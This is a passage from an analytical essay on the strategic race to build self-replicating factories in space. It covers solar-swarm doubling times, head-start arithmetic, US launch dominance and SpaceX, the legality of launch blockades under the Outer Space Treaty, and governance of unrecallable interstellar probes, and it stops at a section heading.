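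Later parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allow more changes. The third part drops offices and other things that only human workers need, uses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and revives some older production methods. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. The fourth part considers solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25, and finds that solar power and the factories that make it could double in ten days to a month. Binder warns that robots and chips have longer supply chains and might not keep up.

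The one-year doubling time is the best supported of these estimates, but it applies to a complete industrial economy with water, air and hundreds of specialised industries. A seed factory on an asteroid would start with almost none of these. Energy would be easier to get near Mercury than on Earth, because sunlight there is more than six times as strong and a collector has no night, but nearly everything else would be harder. One year is a reasonable guess for a mature system in space, but probably too fast for the first one.

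### Stone's 80-fold lead

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, argued in late 2025 that the first actor to start building a swarm could end up controlling most of the Sun's energy. In his scenario, the builder mines metal-rich asteroids instead of Mercury. He thinks construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, a range he describes as his subjective opinion.

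His main example is a company or country that invests $500 million in a first array of collectors. Four years after the feedback loop begins, the array is about 80 times its original size, so a rival that had just noticed would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. After five years, the array is about 150 times its original size.

The multiplication is correct, and growing 80-fold in four years implies a doubling time of about 7.6 months, close to Armstrong and Sandberg's. But growth slows in Stone's figures. At the average pace of the first four years, the array would be about 240 times its original size after five years, not 150. They come from his own version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, which he had not published, so it is hard to tell why growth slows.

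The bill for catching up depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in four years | Cost of matching a $500 million array |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months (implied by Stone) | 80-fold | $40 billion |
| 1 year | 16-fold | $8 billion |
| 5 years | 1.7-fold | $0.9 billion |

Even $40 billion is less than a twentieth of what the United States spends on its armed forces each year. Stone's stronger argument is that making and launching 80 times as much equipment might take too long whatever the budget. The $500 million was only an example, and it looks low, because Metzger and colleagues estimated that just launching their 12-tonne lunar system into low Earth orbit would cost about that much.

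Stone also wrote that 0.1% of a swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as the Earth. That figure is too low if the comparison is with the 18 trillion watts people use now. A thousandth of the Sun's output, converted at one-third efficiency, would be about 7 billion times that. The correction strengthens his argument, since it makes a small part of a swarm even more valuable. He is also right that 0.1% comes late in the project, when only ten of the 55 doublings would remain.

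### Hiding the collectors and shading a rival's

A head start lasts longer if nobody notices it. Stone suggests that a builder could pass as an ordinary mining company, turn its thin collectors edge-on to Earth, or work on the far side of the Sun. He gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could stay hidden, and even then not for long.

Collectors in the asteroid belt can't stay edge-on to the Earth while they work, because they have to face the Sun, and from there the Earth and the Sun are in nearly the same direction. At 2.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the two are never more than about 22 degrees apart, so the collectors would show the Earth almost their full face. A good mirror might reflect little light toward the Earth, but the equipment at its focus would still give off heat that infrared telescopes can detect. One square kilometre of collectors catches slightly more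 sunlight than an asteroid one kilometre across, and astronomers have already found most near-Earth asteroids of that size.

An operator could hide the purpose of its solar collectors more easily than the collectors themselves. The first ones could be built near an asteroid mine and used to power it. Asteroid mining is probably lawful, and no treaty requires the operator to report its growth rate, so rivals could see the collectors for years without knowing what the operator planned to do with them. But the development programme would be hard to disguise, since it would probably take thousands of engineers and many test flights.

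Stone's other tactic is to build closer to the Sun and shade a rival's collectors. Each side would then have a reason to move inwards until its collectors became too hot. Shading would do little harm early on, because collectors on inner orbits move faster than those on outer ones and don't stay in line with a particular target. If the first builder's swarm blocks 0.1% of the Sun's light, a rival farther out loses about 0.1% of its power on average. The loss becomes serious only when the first swarm blocks a large share of the Sun's light, and by then its owner would already be far ahead.

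Crowding could hurt both the leader and its rivals. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) repeats the estimate that a swarm made from Mercury might take only decades, but warns that the collectors would need active guidance to keep one collision from setting off many others. A rival that could not catch up could therefore still threaten the whole swarm with debris.

### Rivals that start at once

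If a one-year delay were decisive, no country that had the technology would wait a year, so L in the formula would be close to zero and the ratio close to one. A long head start therefore has to come from something that keeps other countries from launching, such as ignorance, lack of technology or lack of access to space.

L is the time a rival needs to notice the first system, decide to respond, build its own and fly it there. If that takes four years and the doubling time is one year, the first system will be 16 times larger than the rival's. If the rival already has a seed factory in storage and needs only 18 months, the first system will be 2.8 times larger. Having a seed factory ready to launch would be a fairly cheap defence against being left behind, but every country that had one would also be closer to launching first.

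Stone answers that countries may have different priorities. A weaker country could put its money into space while stronger ones were busy with their economies or a war on Earth. This is plausible only while the stronger countries fail to see what the weaker one is doing. An existing asteroid-mining company would also already have machines in place, so its effective head start could be longer than the gap between the start dates of the two swarm projects.

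If all countries start the race together, one country is less likely to dominate, but there is even less time to agree on rules. Binder doubts that countries would hold back even from building automated industry on Earth. If the United States refused the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if the two agreed to refuse it, they would still have to stop everyone else.

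### Growth on Earth

The contest might be decided on Earth before anyone builds a swarm. A country that could make self-replicating factories work in space could presumably make them work on Earth, where they would be much easier to supply and repair. Binder calculates that a two-year head start on Earth would give four times the production, which matches the formula for a one-year doubling time.

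In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson examines whether growth alone could let one country overtake all the others. If every country grows exponentially at the same rate, a country with a quarter of world output keeps that share. If growth speeds up as economies get larger, a bigger economy's share rises. But the countries with the other three-quarters could trade with one another and act as a single larger economy, which would outgrow the leader instead.

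A country or bloc would need more than half of world output at the start to win. Forethought considers this possible, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a lead in AI might do something similar for the United States. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would rise from 25% to 73%. The share itself could not grow eightfold, because it would exceed 100%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

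Growth on Earth, however, has a lower limit than growth around the Sun. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) points out that more computation produces more waste heat and that the Earth has little margin for it. If new power plants released 10^15 watts of heat, which is about 55 times present power use and fewer than six doublings away, they would add roughly 2 watts per square metre across the planet. That is comparable to the effect of the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar panels would add less heat because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but Binder's design would cover all the Earth's land at about 6 × 10^15 watts, between eight and nine doublings from today.

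A country that was behind on Earth could therefore overtake the leader in space if the leader stayed on Earth too long. But a country that was well ahead after six or eight doublings would also have the largest space industry, and might be able to block its rivals' launches. Stone thinks the outcome is more likely to be decided on Earth (about 70%) than in the rest of the Solar System (about 30%).

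### Shortages and chips

A system can double only as fast as its slowest part. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the elements its solar design needs with known supplies. Demand for caesium and iodine exceeds present reserves at around 100 trillion watts, between two and three doublings from today's power use. Tin runs short at about ten times that level. Binder thinks these limits can be avoided, for example by taking iodine from seawater or removing caesium from the design.

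Mirrors avoid most of these shortages because they can be made mainly of iron, which is abundant on Mercury and in metal-rich asteroids. Stone suspects that onboard computers, or the argon that some thrusters use as propellant, would limit growth more than solar collectors would. Similarly, one reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling the production of advanced chips on Earth every year could be difficult with present technology, but that a fairly fast expansion was still likely.

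If every collector needs a chip from Earth, the value of a head start depends on who can get chips. The first builder's swarm might double every eight months until it had used up its stock of chips, and then grow only as fast as chip output on Earth. If that output took two years to double, a one-year head start would from then on leave the first swarm only 1.4 times as large as the second. A government that controlled the chip factories could reduce that lead further by supplying the second builder first.

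### Overtaking an early design

The formula assumes that both systems double equally fast, but a later one would probably use better technology. If the first system's doubling time is T1, and the second's is T2 and shorter, the second draws level at a time

t = L × T1 ÷ (T1 − T2)

after the first launch. If the first doubles every year and the second starts two years later but doubles every eight months, it catches up after six years. If it doubles only 10% faster, in 0.9 years, it needs 20 years, and by then the first may have used up the best asteroids.

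A second builder can also catch up by consuming less. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests all its output can grow by 0.8 a year, compared with 0.4 for one that reinvests half. If the second builder started two years late but reinvested everything, while the first sold half its energy to customers on Earth, the second would catch up four years after the first launch. A commercial company with impatient shareholders might therefore lose its lead to a government willing to wait for a return.

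But the first builder would not have to keep its old design. If its factories were general-purpose, like von Neumann's constructor, they might need only new instructions by radio to start making the better version, and the first builder would have many more factories than its rival. The second builder could then overtake it only by keeping the new design secret or by using a process that the older factories could not carry out. An early system that could copy only itself would be much easier to overtake. A builder that expected rivals would therefore have a reason to make its machines as general-purpose as possible, even though this would also make them harder to inspect or limit.

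## One country's lead in launch capacity

Only the seed factory has to be launched from Earth, because its copies are built in space. Whoever controls the rockets can therefore decide whether a lunar mine or a solar swarm gets started. Few organisations have that control. The venture capital firm a16z counts 14 that successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025: six in China, four in the United States and four elsewhere.

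### Mass to orbit

The United States is far ahead in launch capacity, mainly because of SpaceX. The table combines the 2025 review and the second-quarter 2026 edition of *Global Orbital Space Launches*, both by the consultancy BryceTech. CASC is China's main state-owned space company.

| | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launches, world | 325 | 81 |
| Launches, United States | 193 | 47 |
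| Launches, China | 93 | 26 |
| Spacecraft mass, world (tonnes) | 2,712 | 733 |
| Spacecraft mass, SpaceX (tonnes) | 2,225 (82%) | 491 (67%) |
| Spacecraft mass, CASC (tonnes) | 262 (10%) | 86 (12%) |

One quarter of data is too little to show that SpaceX's lead is shrinking. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, calculate that in 2025 SpaceX carried 94% of the mass launched by the United States and CASC carried 93% of the mass launched by China. Combining these shares with BryceTech's totals gives about 2,370 tonnes for the United States, or 87% of the mass launched worldwide, and about 280 tonnes for China, or 10%. China made 29% of the launches, so it is much further behind in mass than in number of launches.

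The lead is recent. In 2014, SpaceX accounted for less than 10% of the mass launched worldwide. The company then learned to land and reuse its boosters, and created its own demand for launches with its Starlink satellite internet network, which accounted for 72% of its launches in 2025. Since launches depend partly on demand, a country may have been able to send up more than the figures show.

The heavier the seed factory, the more the lead matters for a first launch. Metzger's rule of thumb is that landing 100 tonnes on the Moon requires putting 400 tonnes into low Earth orbit. At their 2025 rates, American rockets would take two months to carry that much, and Chinese rockets about 17 months. But the 7.7-tonne first set of equipment that Metzger and colleagues described would need only 31 tonnes in orbit. Chinese rockets carry that much in six weeks, so if a seed that small works, the eightfold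 American lead would hardly delay China.

### Starship and China's reusable rockets

Starship could make the gap much wider. SpaceX is aiming for 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit with both stages reusable, according to Starburst's *Launch after launch*. The rocket made its first successful orbital flight in September 2026. On its next flight, which began on 13 November, the upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned to Texas, where the launch tower's arms caught it for the first time. A low-fuel alarm cut short the booster's return, and SpaceX lost it over the Gulf of Mexico. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* notes that SpaceX has never recovered both stages from one flight and that a single catch does not show the rocket is ready for routine service.

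For a lunar seed factory, orbital refuelling matters more than SpaceX's catch of Starship's upper stage. Starship has to refuel in orbit before it can land on the Moon, and SpaceX has not yet demonstrated such refuelling, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026).

China recovered an orbital booster for the first time in July 2026, when a ship caught the first stage of a Long March 10B in a net. The private company LandSpace landed a Zhuque-3 booster on legs in August. The reusable version of the Long March 10B carries about 16 tonnes to low orbit, according to the Russian report *Китай ускоряет создание многоразовых ракет* (2026). At that capacity, the 400 tonnes would take 25 flights, compared with four for Starship. LandSpace's recovered engines passed their tests in November, but China has yet to refly a booster (Chu, 2026, *All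 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*). SpaceX first reflew one in 2017. The Long March 9, a Chinese rocket on Starship's scale, is further off, and *China recovered its first reusable rocket and showed a new way* (2026) gives no date for it.

### The 99% estimate

Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) puts the US share of global launch capacity at around 99% once Starship is flying. Musk had already predicted that SpaceX alone might reach 98% in 2027 (Asianet Newsable, 2025). Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed the consequences of this lead with Davidson in November 2026.

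The 99% estimate is plausible but would be hard to reach. Other countries launched about 345 tonnes in 2025. If that figure stayed the same, the United States would need to launch roughly 34,000 tonnes a year to account for 99% of the mass launched worldwide. That would take more than 300 full Starship flights a year on top of its present launches. The FAA is studying up to 100 Starship flights a year from Texas and has finished an environmental study covering 44 from Florida, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026). Those 144 flights would bring the American share to about 98%. If other countries tripled the mass they launch, reaching 99% would take about 1,000 Starship flights a year.

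Even a 99% share would not prevent a rival's first launch. The remaining 1%, 345 tonnes in this example, is almost enough to land one 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon every year. To keep a rival from starting, the United States would have to stop all of the rival's launches. A larger share would, however, let a country build up its industry in space sooner. Parrack and Davidson discussed whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. The head-start formula suggests that it could, because a country that can ship 99 times as much equipment can make up for starting six or seven doublings late, provided that it has that many factories to ship.

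### Refusing permission at home

The United States can refuse a licence for any launch from its territory or by its own companies. This control has the firmest legal basis, because it carries out the duty of supervision in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The FAA already licenses the launches that carry most of the mass leaving Earth.

An American company can also lawfully turn away a foreign payload, since the freedom to use space does not oblige anyone to sell a launch. Japan has its own rockets, so a refusal would only delay it. A country without rockets would have to ask China or another launching country, and the FAA has no authority over those launches.

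The government may also be reluctant to refuse its own companies. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that rivalry with China encourages Washington to be lenient with SpaceX, because restraining the company might slow the country down. They compare SpaceX to the East India Companies, and find that once governments depended on a dominant company, they tended to reform it only after a crisis. The comparison exaggerates SpaceX's independence, because the British company's charter let it wage war, while SpaceX cannot launch without a federal licence. But a government that needs SpaceX for its military satellites and Moon landings will hesitate to withhold a licence.

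### Keeping other countries on the ground

Parrack and Davidson also considered whether the United States could block its rivals from reaching space. They discussed the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the proposed US missile shield. An interceptor that can hit a missile on its way up could in principle hit a rocket carrying a seed factory. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking American systems, using ground-based lasers, or attacking launch sites. Starship has flown only from Texas so far, so much of the projected lead depends on a single site.

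A blockade of this kind would be very hard to defend legally. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives every country the freedom to use space, but a country prevented from launching could make little use of that freedom. Article III applies international law, including the UN Charter, to activities in space. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits States from threatening force as well as using it, so the United States would probably break the law just by announcing that it would shoot down unapproved rockets. Jamming a launch is less clearly a use of force, but it would still conflict with the treaty's principles of free access and due regard for other States' interests.

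The United States might claim self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a State may also act against an imminent attack, but a factory on its way to the Moon is not an attack. Even if its copies had no working limit on replication, the harm would build up over years, leaving time for other measures. The claim would be stronger if the payload were a disguised weapon.

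The Security Council could authorise a blockade, because it can order States to stop something that threatens international peace, and its orders prevail over other treaties. In a close precedent, the Council prohibited North Korea in 2009 from making any launch that used ballistic missile technology, which in practice covers satellite launches, but North Korea has put several satellites into orbit since then. The Council could not act against China, Russia or the United States, since each can veto its resolutions.

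Marcuzzi and Terzi note that the Outer Space Treaty has no enforcement mechanism, so law alone might not deter a determined government. Parrack nevertheless expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. The danger of nuclear war is a good reason to agree with him, because a network that could stop every Chinese rocket might also stop many Chinese missiles. CSIS's *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025) reports that Russia and China already call Golden Dome destabilising. The United States would also have the most to lose from fighting in orbit, where SpaceX alone operates about 9,600 satellites, according to Fortune (2026).

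Leaders who would never risk a war over communications satellites might risk one if they thought the first seed factory would determine who controlled most of the Sun's energy. China cannot rely on American restraint, so it has a reason to launch before a blockade becomes possible.

### SpaceX's own decisions

SpaceX needs a federal licence to carry a seed factory but can refuse to carry one without anyone's permission. Naked Science's *Первая попытка полного спасения ракеты в истории наполовину не удалась* (2026) reports that the company has stopped taking outside orders for Falcon 9 launches after 2028, although satellite operators have hundreds of satellites in storage. This decision affects who can reach space and when, even though it looks like an ordinary business decision to move customers to Starship.

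The conflict of interest would be greater for a seed factory. SpaceX lists manufacturing and energy production on the Moon among its plans for growth, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), so it might have to decide whether to carry a competitor's factory to a site it wants for its own. Musk would have the final say, because SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that he will be able to control shareholder votes, including elections to the board.

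Marcuzzi and Terzi want the US government to write conditions on competition and data access into its launch contracts, keep alternative launch capacity available, and put public representatives on the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure, according to a summary from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026). Blue Origin, which is also spending private money on a very large rocket, is the obvious alternative. A second company would make a refusal by SpaceX less damaging, but it would also be able to launch a seed factory, which could make control harder.

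### Launches from the Moon

All of these controls apply to machines that start from Earth. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes about a twenty-second of the energy per kilogram that escaping Earth's does, and there is no air resistance. A lunar factory with an electromagnetic launcher could send new seed factories to the asteroids or towards the Sun without using a rocket from Earth. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, a record of the world's launches, already has a category for launches from the surface of another world. American law might still require an American operator to get a licence for a launch from the Moon, but officials could not physically hold the payload while they decided.

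A lead in rockets also matters less as the machines multiply. Suppose a 100-tonne lunar factory with full closure doubles every year. The table compares the mass it builds with the mass that rockets could land on the Moon, assuming they can land a quarter of what they put into low orbit.

| Rockets available | Tonnes landed per year | First year in which the system builds more |
|---|---|---|
| China's in 2025 | 70 | 1 |
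| The whole world's in 2025 | 680 | 4 |
| American rockets with a 99% share | 8,500 | 8 |
| Enough for a million tonnes to orbit | 250,000 | 13 |

Increasing launch mass from the world's 2025 total to a million tonnes, nearly 370 times as much, postpones the crossover by only nine years. Lower closure would keep launch control valuable for longer.

Governments therefore have to settle their conditions before the first seed factory is launched. If they agreed on a limit in the fourth year, they could still block new seed factories and spare parts, but a system with full closure would need neither. Setting the rules late would also favour whoever had launched early. If the United States announced that it would close access to space in two years, every country with a nearly finished seed factory would try to launch it before then.

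### The case for a single gatekeeper

Dominance by one country could make a reckless launch less likely. Suppose ten countries can launch seed factories, and each has a 2% chance per year of approving an unsafe one. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one country does so within ten years is 87%, compared with 18% if only one country can launch. A country with no rivals could also spend an extra year testing its factories' copying limits without being overtaken.

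The calculation assumes that the gatekeeper is as careful as each of the ten countries and launches no more often. A dominant country would probably launch more, because it has the most rockets and the most to gain. If its annual risk were 10%, its ten-year risk would be 65%, and most of the advantage would be gone. Concentrating launch in one country leaves fewer countries that could make a mistake, but if that country approved something reckless, no other country could stop it.

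The same problem exists inside the country if one company owns nearly all the rockets. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) contrasts SpaceX's dominance with the treaty's description of space as "the province of all mankind". That phrase supports other countries' demand to inspect a seed factory before launch, though it does not give them a veto. The United States would have little need to agree to inspections while it was far ahead.

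Parrack and Davidson discuss how the American lead in launch capacity could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race takes place. The United States could offer not to block Chinese launches in return for shared limits on seed factories, perhaps including an agreed delay. That offer is worth most to China before either country has a factory on the Moon, and very little once a Chinese factory there can build and launch its own successors.

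## An interstellar probe that cannot be recalled

Officials can stop a lunar factory they regret approving by sending an order that arrives in just over a second, or another spacecraft that arrives in days, but they may have nothing to send that would reach an interstellar probe in time. Suppose the lunar company launches a self-replicating probe towards Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, 4.24 light-years away.

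### Orders that take four years to arrive

A radio signal takes 4.24 years to reach Proxima Centauri, and a reply takes just as long to return. If the probe's machines double in number every year, they will have multiplied about 360-fold between sending a report and receiving an order in response.

The probe cannot turn back, because after launch it has only enough fuel left to brake at its destination. The company could still order it to shut down, but to prevent any copying at the star, the order would have to reach the probe before it gets there.

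| Speed of the probe | Travel time to Proxima Centauri | Latest time after launch to send the order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 75,000 years | 75,000 years |
| 10% of light speed | 42 years | 38 years |
| 20% of light speed | 21 years | 17 years |
| 50% of light speed | 8.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 99% of light speed | 4.3 years | 16 days |

A slow probe therefore gives a government a long time to change its mind, provided that the probe still receives and obeys commands. A more cautious design would have the probe report its arrival and wait for permission before copying itself. That would add 8.5 years at Proxima Centauri but 200 years at a star 100 light-years away, a delay that few companies would accept.

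### Tipler's few cheap probes

The American physicist Frank Tipler made self-replicating probes famous around 1980 with an argument about aliens. He reasoned that if any civilisation in our galaxy had built such probes, they would have arrived here long ago. Nobody has seen one, so he concluded that no such civilisation exists.

His economic argument matters even if he was wrong about aliens. The sender pays for only a few probes, enough to make sure that at least one copies itself at another star. Its descendants then explore the rest of the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species", according to a passage that Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes.

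Tipler gave his assumptions in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, an exchange of letters in Physics Today in March 1982. A probe with a payload of 1,000 tons would travel at 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of light speed, and copy itself using material from asteroids and comets. Fuel would be the main cost. If it were priced like petrol, each probe would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion, depending on where it started.

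Tipler estimated that the probes would fill the galaxy in 300 million years, but at that speed, 30 kilometres a second, crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light-years would take a billion years. His estimate fits 100 kilometres a second, the speed that the astronomer Frank Drake attributed to him in the same exchange. Both times are short compared with the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

Drake doubted that anyone would pay for results that might come 100,000 years later. A probe travelling at 10% of light speed might produce results in about 100 years, but he calculated that launching it would take as much energy as the United States produced in a century. Tipler answered that nuclear explosions could propel it for about $100 trillion, and that 400 years of falling fuel prices might reduce this to $100 billion. A solar swarm would settle the argument about energy, because a thousandth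 of a complete one would supply the launch energy in less than a tenth of a second, but it is harder to answer Drake's doubt that anyone would pay for such distant results.

Even slow probes can explore much faster if they copy themselves. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) simulated the exploration of 200,000 stars by probes that could reach only Voyager 1's top speed under their own power. A single probe needed about 10 billion years, while self-replicating probes needed 5 to 10 million. Using the stars' gravity to gain speed cut the time to about 100 million years for a single probe and one million for self-replicating probes. Nicholson and Forgan generously assumed that probes copied themselves perfectly from gas collected in flight and always knew where all the others were going.

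Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, calculates that 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes if each made two copies per generation. He expects them to fill the galaxy in about a million years at 10% of light speed. That time is reasonable, but 24 generations are far too few to cover the galaxy. He assumes each trip takes about 100 years, which is 10 light-years at that speed, so 24 trips would reach at most 240 light-years, a region with roughly 230,000 stars. Crossing the galaxy in 10-light-year trips would take about 10,000 generations, which weakens his argument that the probes would have too few generations to evolve.

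The calculation can also be used to limit how far the probes spread. If no probe can travel more than 10 light-years, a working cap of ten generations keeps every probe within 100 light-years of the Sun.

### Sagan and Newman's prudent civilisation

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes. According to Centauri Dreams, they argued that the probes would endanger their makers and any species they met, and would eventually consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw materials. Sagan and Newman assumed a much faster rate of copying than Tipler did.

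The probes' total mass depends on whether they stop copying themselves once they have visited a star. One 1,000-ton probe at each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars would add up to less than a thousandth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. But if a single 1,000-ton probe and its copies kept doubling in number, they would outweigh all those stars after fewer than 120 doublings. Travel between stars would slow the doubling long before then, but the probes could still use up the asteroids around each star they reached.

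According to Nicholson and Forgan, Tipler argued that careful designers should be able to protect probes from harmful mutations at least as well as evolution has protected living things, since evolution has no foresight. Nicholson and Forgan agree that the danger of mutation is not enough to stop every civilisation from building probes. Ellery's reasons for building them include scouting ahead of migrants, gaining a first-mover advantage and insuring against a disaster at home.

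Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, took a middle position in his letter to Physics Today. He thought a wise society might launch self-replicating probes but keep them within a few hundred parsecs, roughly 1,000 light-years, to protect resources it might want later. The limit would have to keep working over many generations of probes.

Sagan and Newman's argument explains the absence of alien probes only if every civilisation is prudent. On Earth, too, a single company or government could launch a probe that all the others considered reckless. A reader of Centauri Dreams similarly noted that countries built some 55,000 nuclear weapons despite the danger to themselves. But those countries could guard their weapons and later dismantle most of them, which nobody could do with probes at a thousand stars.

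### Launches to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation able to reach other stars could also reach other galaxies. The main difference is the length of the trip, and a probe that can stay inactive for thousands of years between stars could probably be made to last for millions.

They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to launch probes to every galaxy that can be reached. Fixed launchers would accelerate the probes, which would carry fuel only for braking:

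| Speed | Braking engine | Mass at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms |

In all three designs, the part that copies itself weighs 30 grams. "Eternity in Six Hours" compares it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The 30-gram figure is the weakest part of the calculation, since the lunar factory designed in 1980 was about 3 million times heavier. The paper suggests 500 tonnes as an upper limit. If energy use rose in proportion to mass, launching the heavier version would take the Sun's whole output for more than 11,000 years.

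With the light version, the owner of a small part of a solar swarm could decide alone to launch. A thousandth of a swarm, at one-third efficiency, would collect the required energy in about two years. The probes would fly directly to their target galaxies, so a single launch programme could start self-replicating systems in millions of galaxies. Even a report from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take 2.5 million years to arrive.

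### When a later launch arrives first

The first country to launch may not be the first to arrive. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) describes an "incentive trap" in which civilisations keep postponing a voyage because they expect a faster ship to overtake it. He uses a wait calculation to find the launch date that gives the earliest arrival.

Suppose that the top speed doubles every h years and that the trip would take τ years if the probe left today. A probe that leaves after t years arrives in year

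t + τ / 2^(t/h)

The first term is the wait before launch and the second is the travel time. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) uses the example of a 100-year trip and a speed that doubles every 15 years.

| Launch year | Length of trip (years) | Arrival year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 50 | 65 |
| 30 | 25 | 55 |
| 33 | 21.8 | 54.8 |
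| 45 | 12.5 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 6.3 | 66.3 |

A probe that leaves in year 33 arrives 45 years before one that leaves immediately. Waiting longer adds more delay than the extra speed saves. The best time to leave is when the trip takes h / ln 2, or 21.6 years in this example, however far away the star is. If the trip is already shorter than that, there is no point in waiting.

The launch date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Kennedy's example was a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away, with speeds growing by 1.4% a year. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) gives his result as a wait of 635 years followed by a 145-year trip, but Heller reports a total of 712 years.

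Heller's own growth rate of 4.72% a year comes from comparing an 1804 steam locomotive with Voyager 1, and is probably too optimistic for the near future. Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and is still the fastest spacecraft leaving the solar system, so that record has not doubled in nearly 50 years.

Waiting for a faster probe stops making sense as speeds approach a ceiling, because later probes can't gain enough speed to make up for the delay. That ceiling is at most the speed of light, though engineering might set a lower one. At Heller's growth rate, waiting no longer leads to an earlier arrival once probes reach about 20% of light speed for Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, or 57% for a star 16.6 light-years away. Other galaxies are so distant that small gains in speed can justify waiting even near light speed. A probe sent to Andromeda at 99.9% of light speed would overtake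 one that had left 20,000 years earlier at 99%.

While probe speeds are still improving, governments therefore have less reason to rush than they do with a solar swarm. A country could spend 30 years negotiating rules and testing its probe and still arrive before a rival that launched immediately. Once speeds are close to their limit, the probe that launches first arrives first. If the machines double every year at the destination, arriving five years earlier gives a 32-fold lead in numbers. In a follow-up to his wait calculation, Kennedy (2013) also expects groups to compete, because only the first to arrive can be sure of a return on their investment.

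Faster probes would also give governments a limited way to respond to a reckless launch. They could send one to arrive first, occupy the best asteroids and watch what the earlier probe did. But the second probe would probably have to copy itself too, and it would be just as hard to control.

### Claims around another star

Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, proposes a three-part test for judging whether a plan for governing interstellar missions is realistic.

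1. **Existing law.** The plan should be compared with the Outer Space Treaty.
2. **Political precedent.** Major space powers will probably resist a new international organisation with authority over them. Some will refuse compulsory sharing of resources, and new space treaties will attract too few of them to matter.
3. **Hard limits.** The plan has to be technically possible, politically reachable from the present situation and sustainable over the long term.

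A plan does not have to pass every part, because the test is mainly for comparing plans. The second part is the least certain. It relies on a few cases, such as the Moon Agreement and the Law of the Sea Convention, and Haqq-Misra calls it a working hypothesis.

A national claim to the planets of Proxima Centauri fails the first part, because a State does not gain title by discovering a planet or reaching it first. A world authority that granted mining rights there would conflict with the second. A plan that required officials on Earth to approve every important decision would fail the third because of the signal delay.

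The plan that does best is much like present law. Each State would keep jurisdiction over its own probe, could use local materials and would have to let others come. These terms would allow one State's self-replicating machines to occupy every useful asteroid around the star without the State claiming any of them.

### Whether Articles II and VI reach that far

The ban on national appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty very probably applies at other stars. It covers "outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies" and sets no outer boundary. But the Moon Agreement is limited to the solar system, which suggests that negotiators included such a limit when they wanted one. Haqq-Misra also reads the Outer Space Treaty as covering interstellar space, although interstellar travel was a remote prospect when governments drafted it.

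Article VI has no boundary either, so the United States would be responsible for the lunar company's probe and have to supervise it continuously. Haqq-Misra thinks some remote supervision is possible, but expects that some decisions on interstellar missions will have to be automated. At Tipler's 30 kilometres a second, the trip to Proxima Centauri would take about 42,000 years. No State has lasted even a quarter of that time, and Article VI has no rule for who takes over a State's responsibility when it disappears.

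The law would be much harder to enforce after launch. Before launch, the United States can refuse a licence or require a shutdown command. Afterwards, it can fine the company or seize its property on Earth, but neither would stop a probe that no longer responded to commands. Other countries could protest or impose sanctions, but they would first need evidence, which might come only from the probe's own reports. Article XII lets them visit installations on celestial bodies, but a visit to another star would be impractical. Liability would not deter the company much either, because other countries are unlikely to have property there for the probe to damage.

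A State could also leave the Outer Space Treaty, which requires one year's notice. Even if its probe travelled at half the speed of light, the State would have time to withdraw before the probe reached Proxima Centauri. Many lawyers think the treaty's ban on appropriation has become customary law and would still bind the State. But Haqq-Misra points out that a State can also ignore a treaty, and that future governments may interpret this one differently.

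### Inhabited worlds

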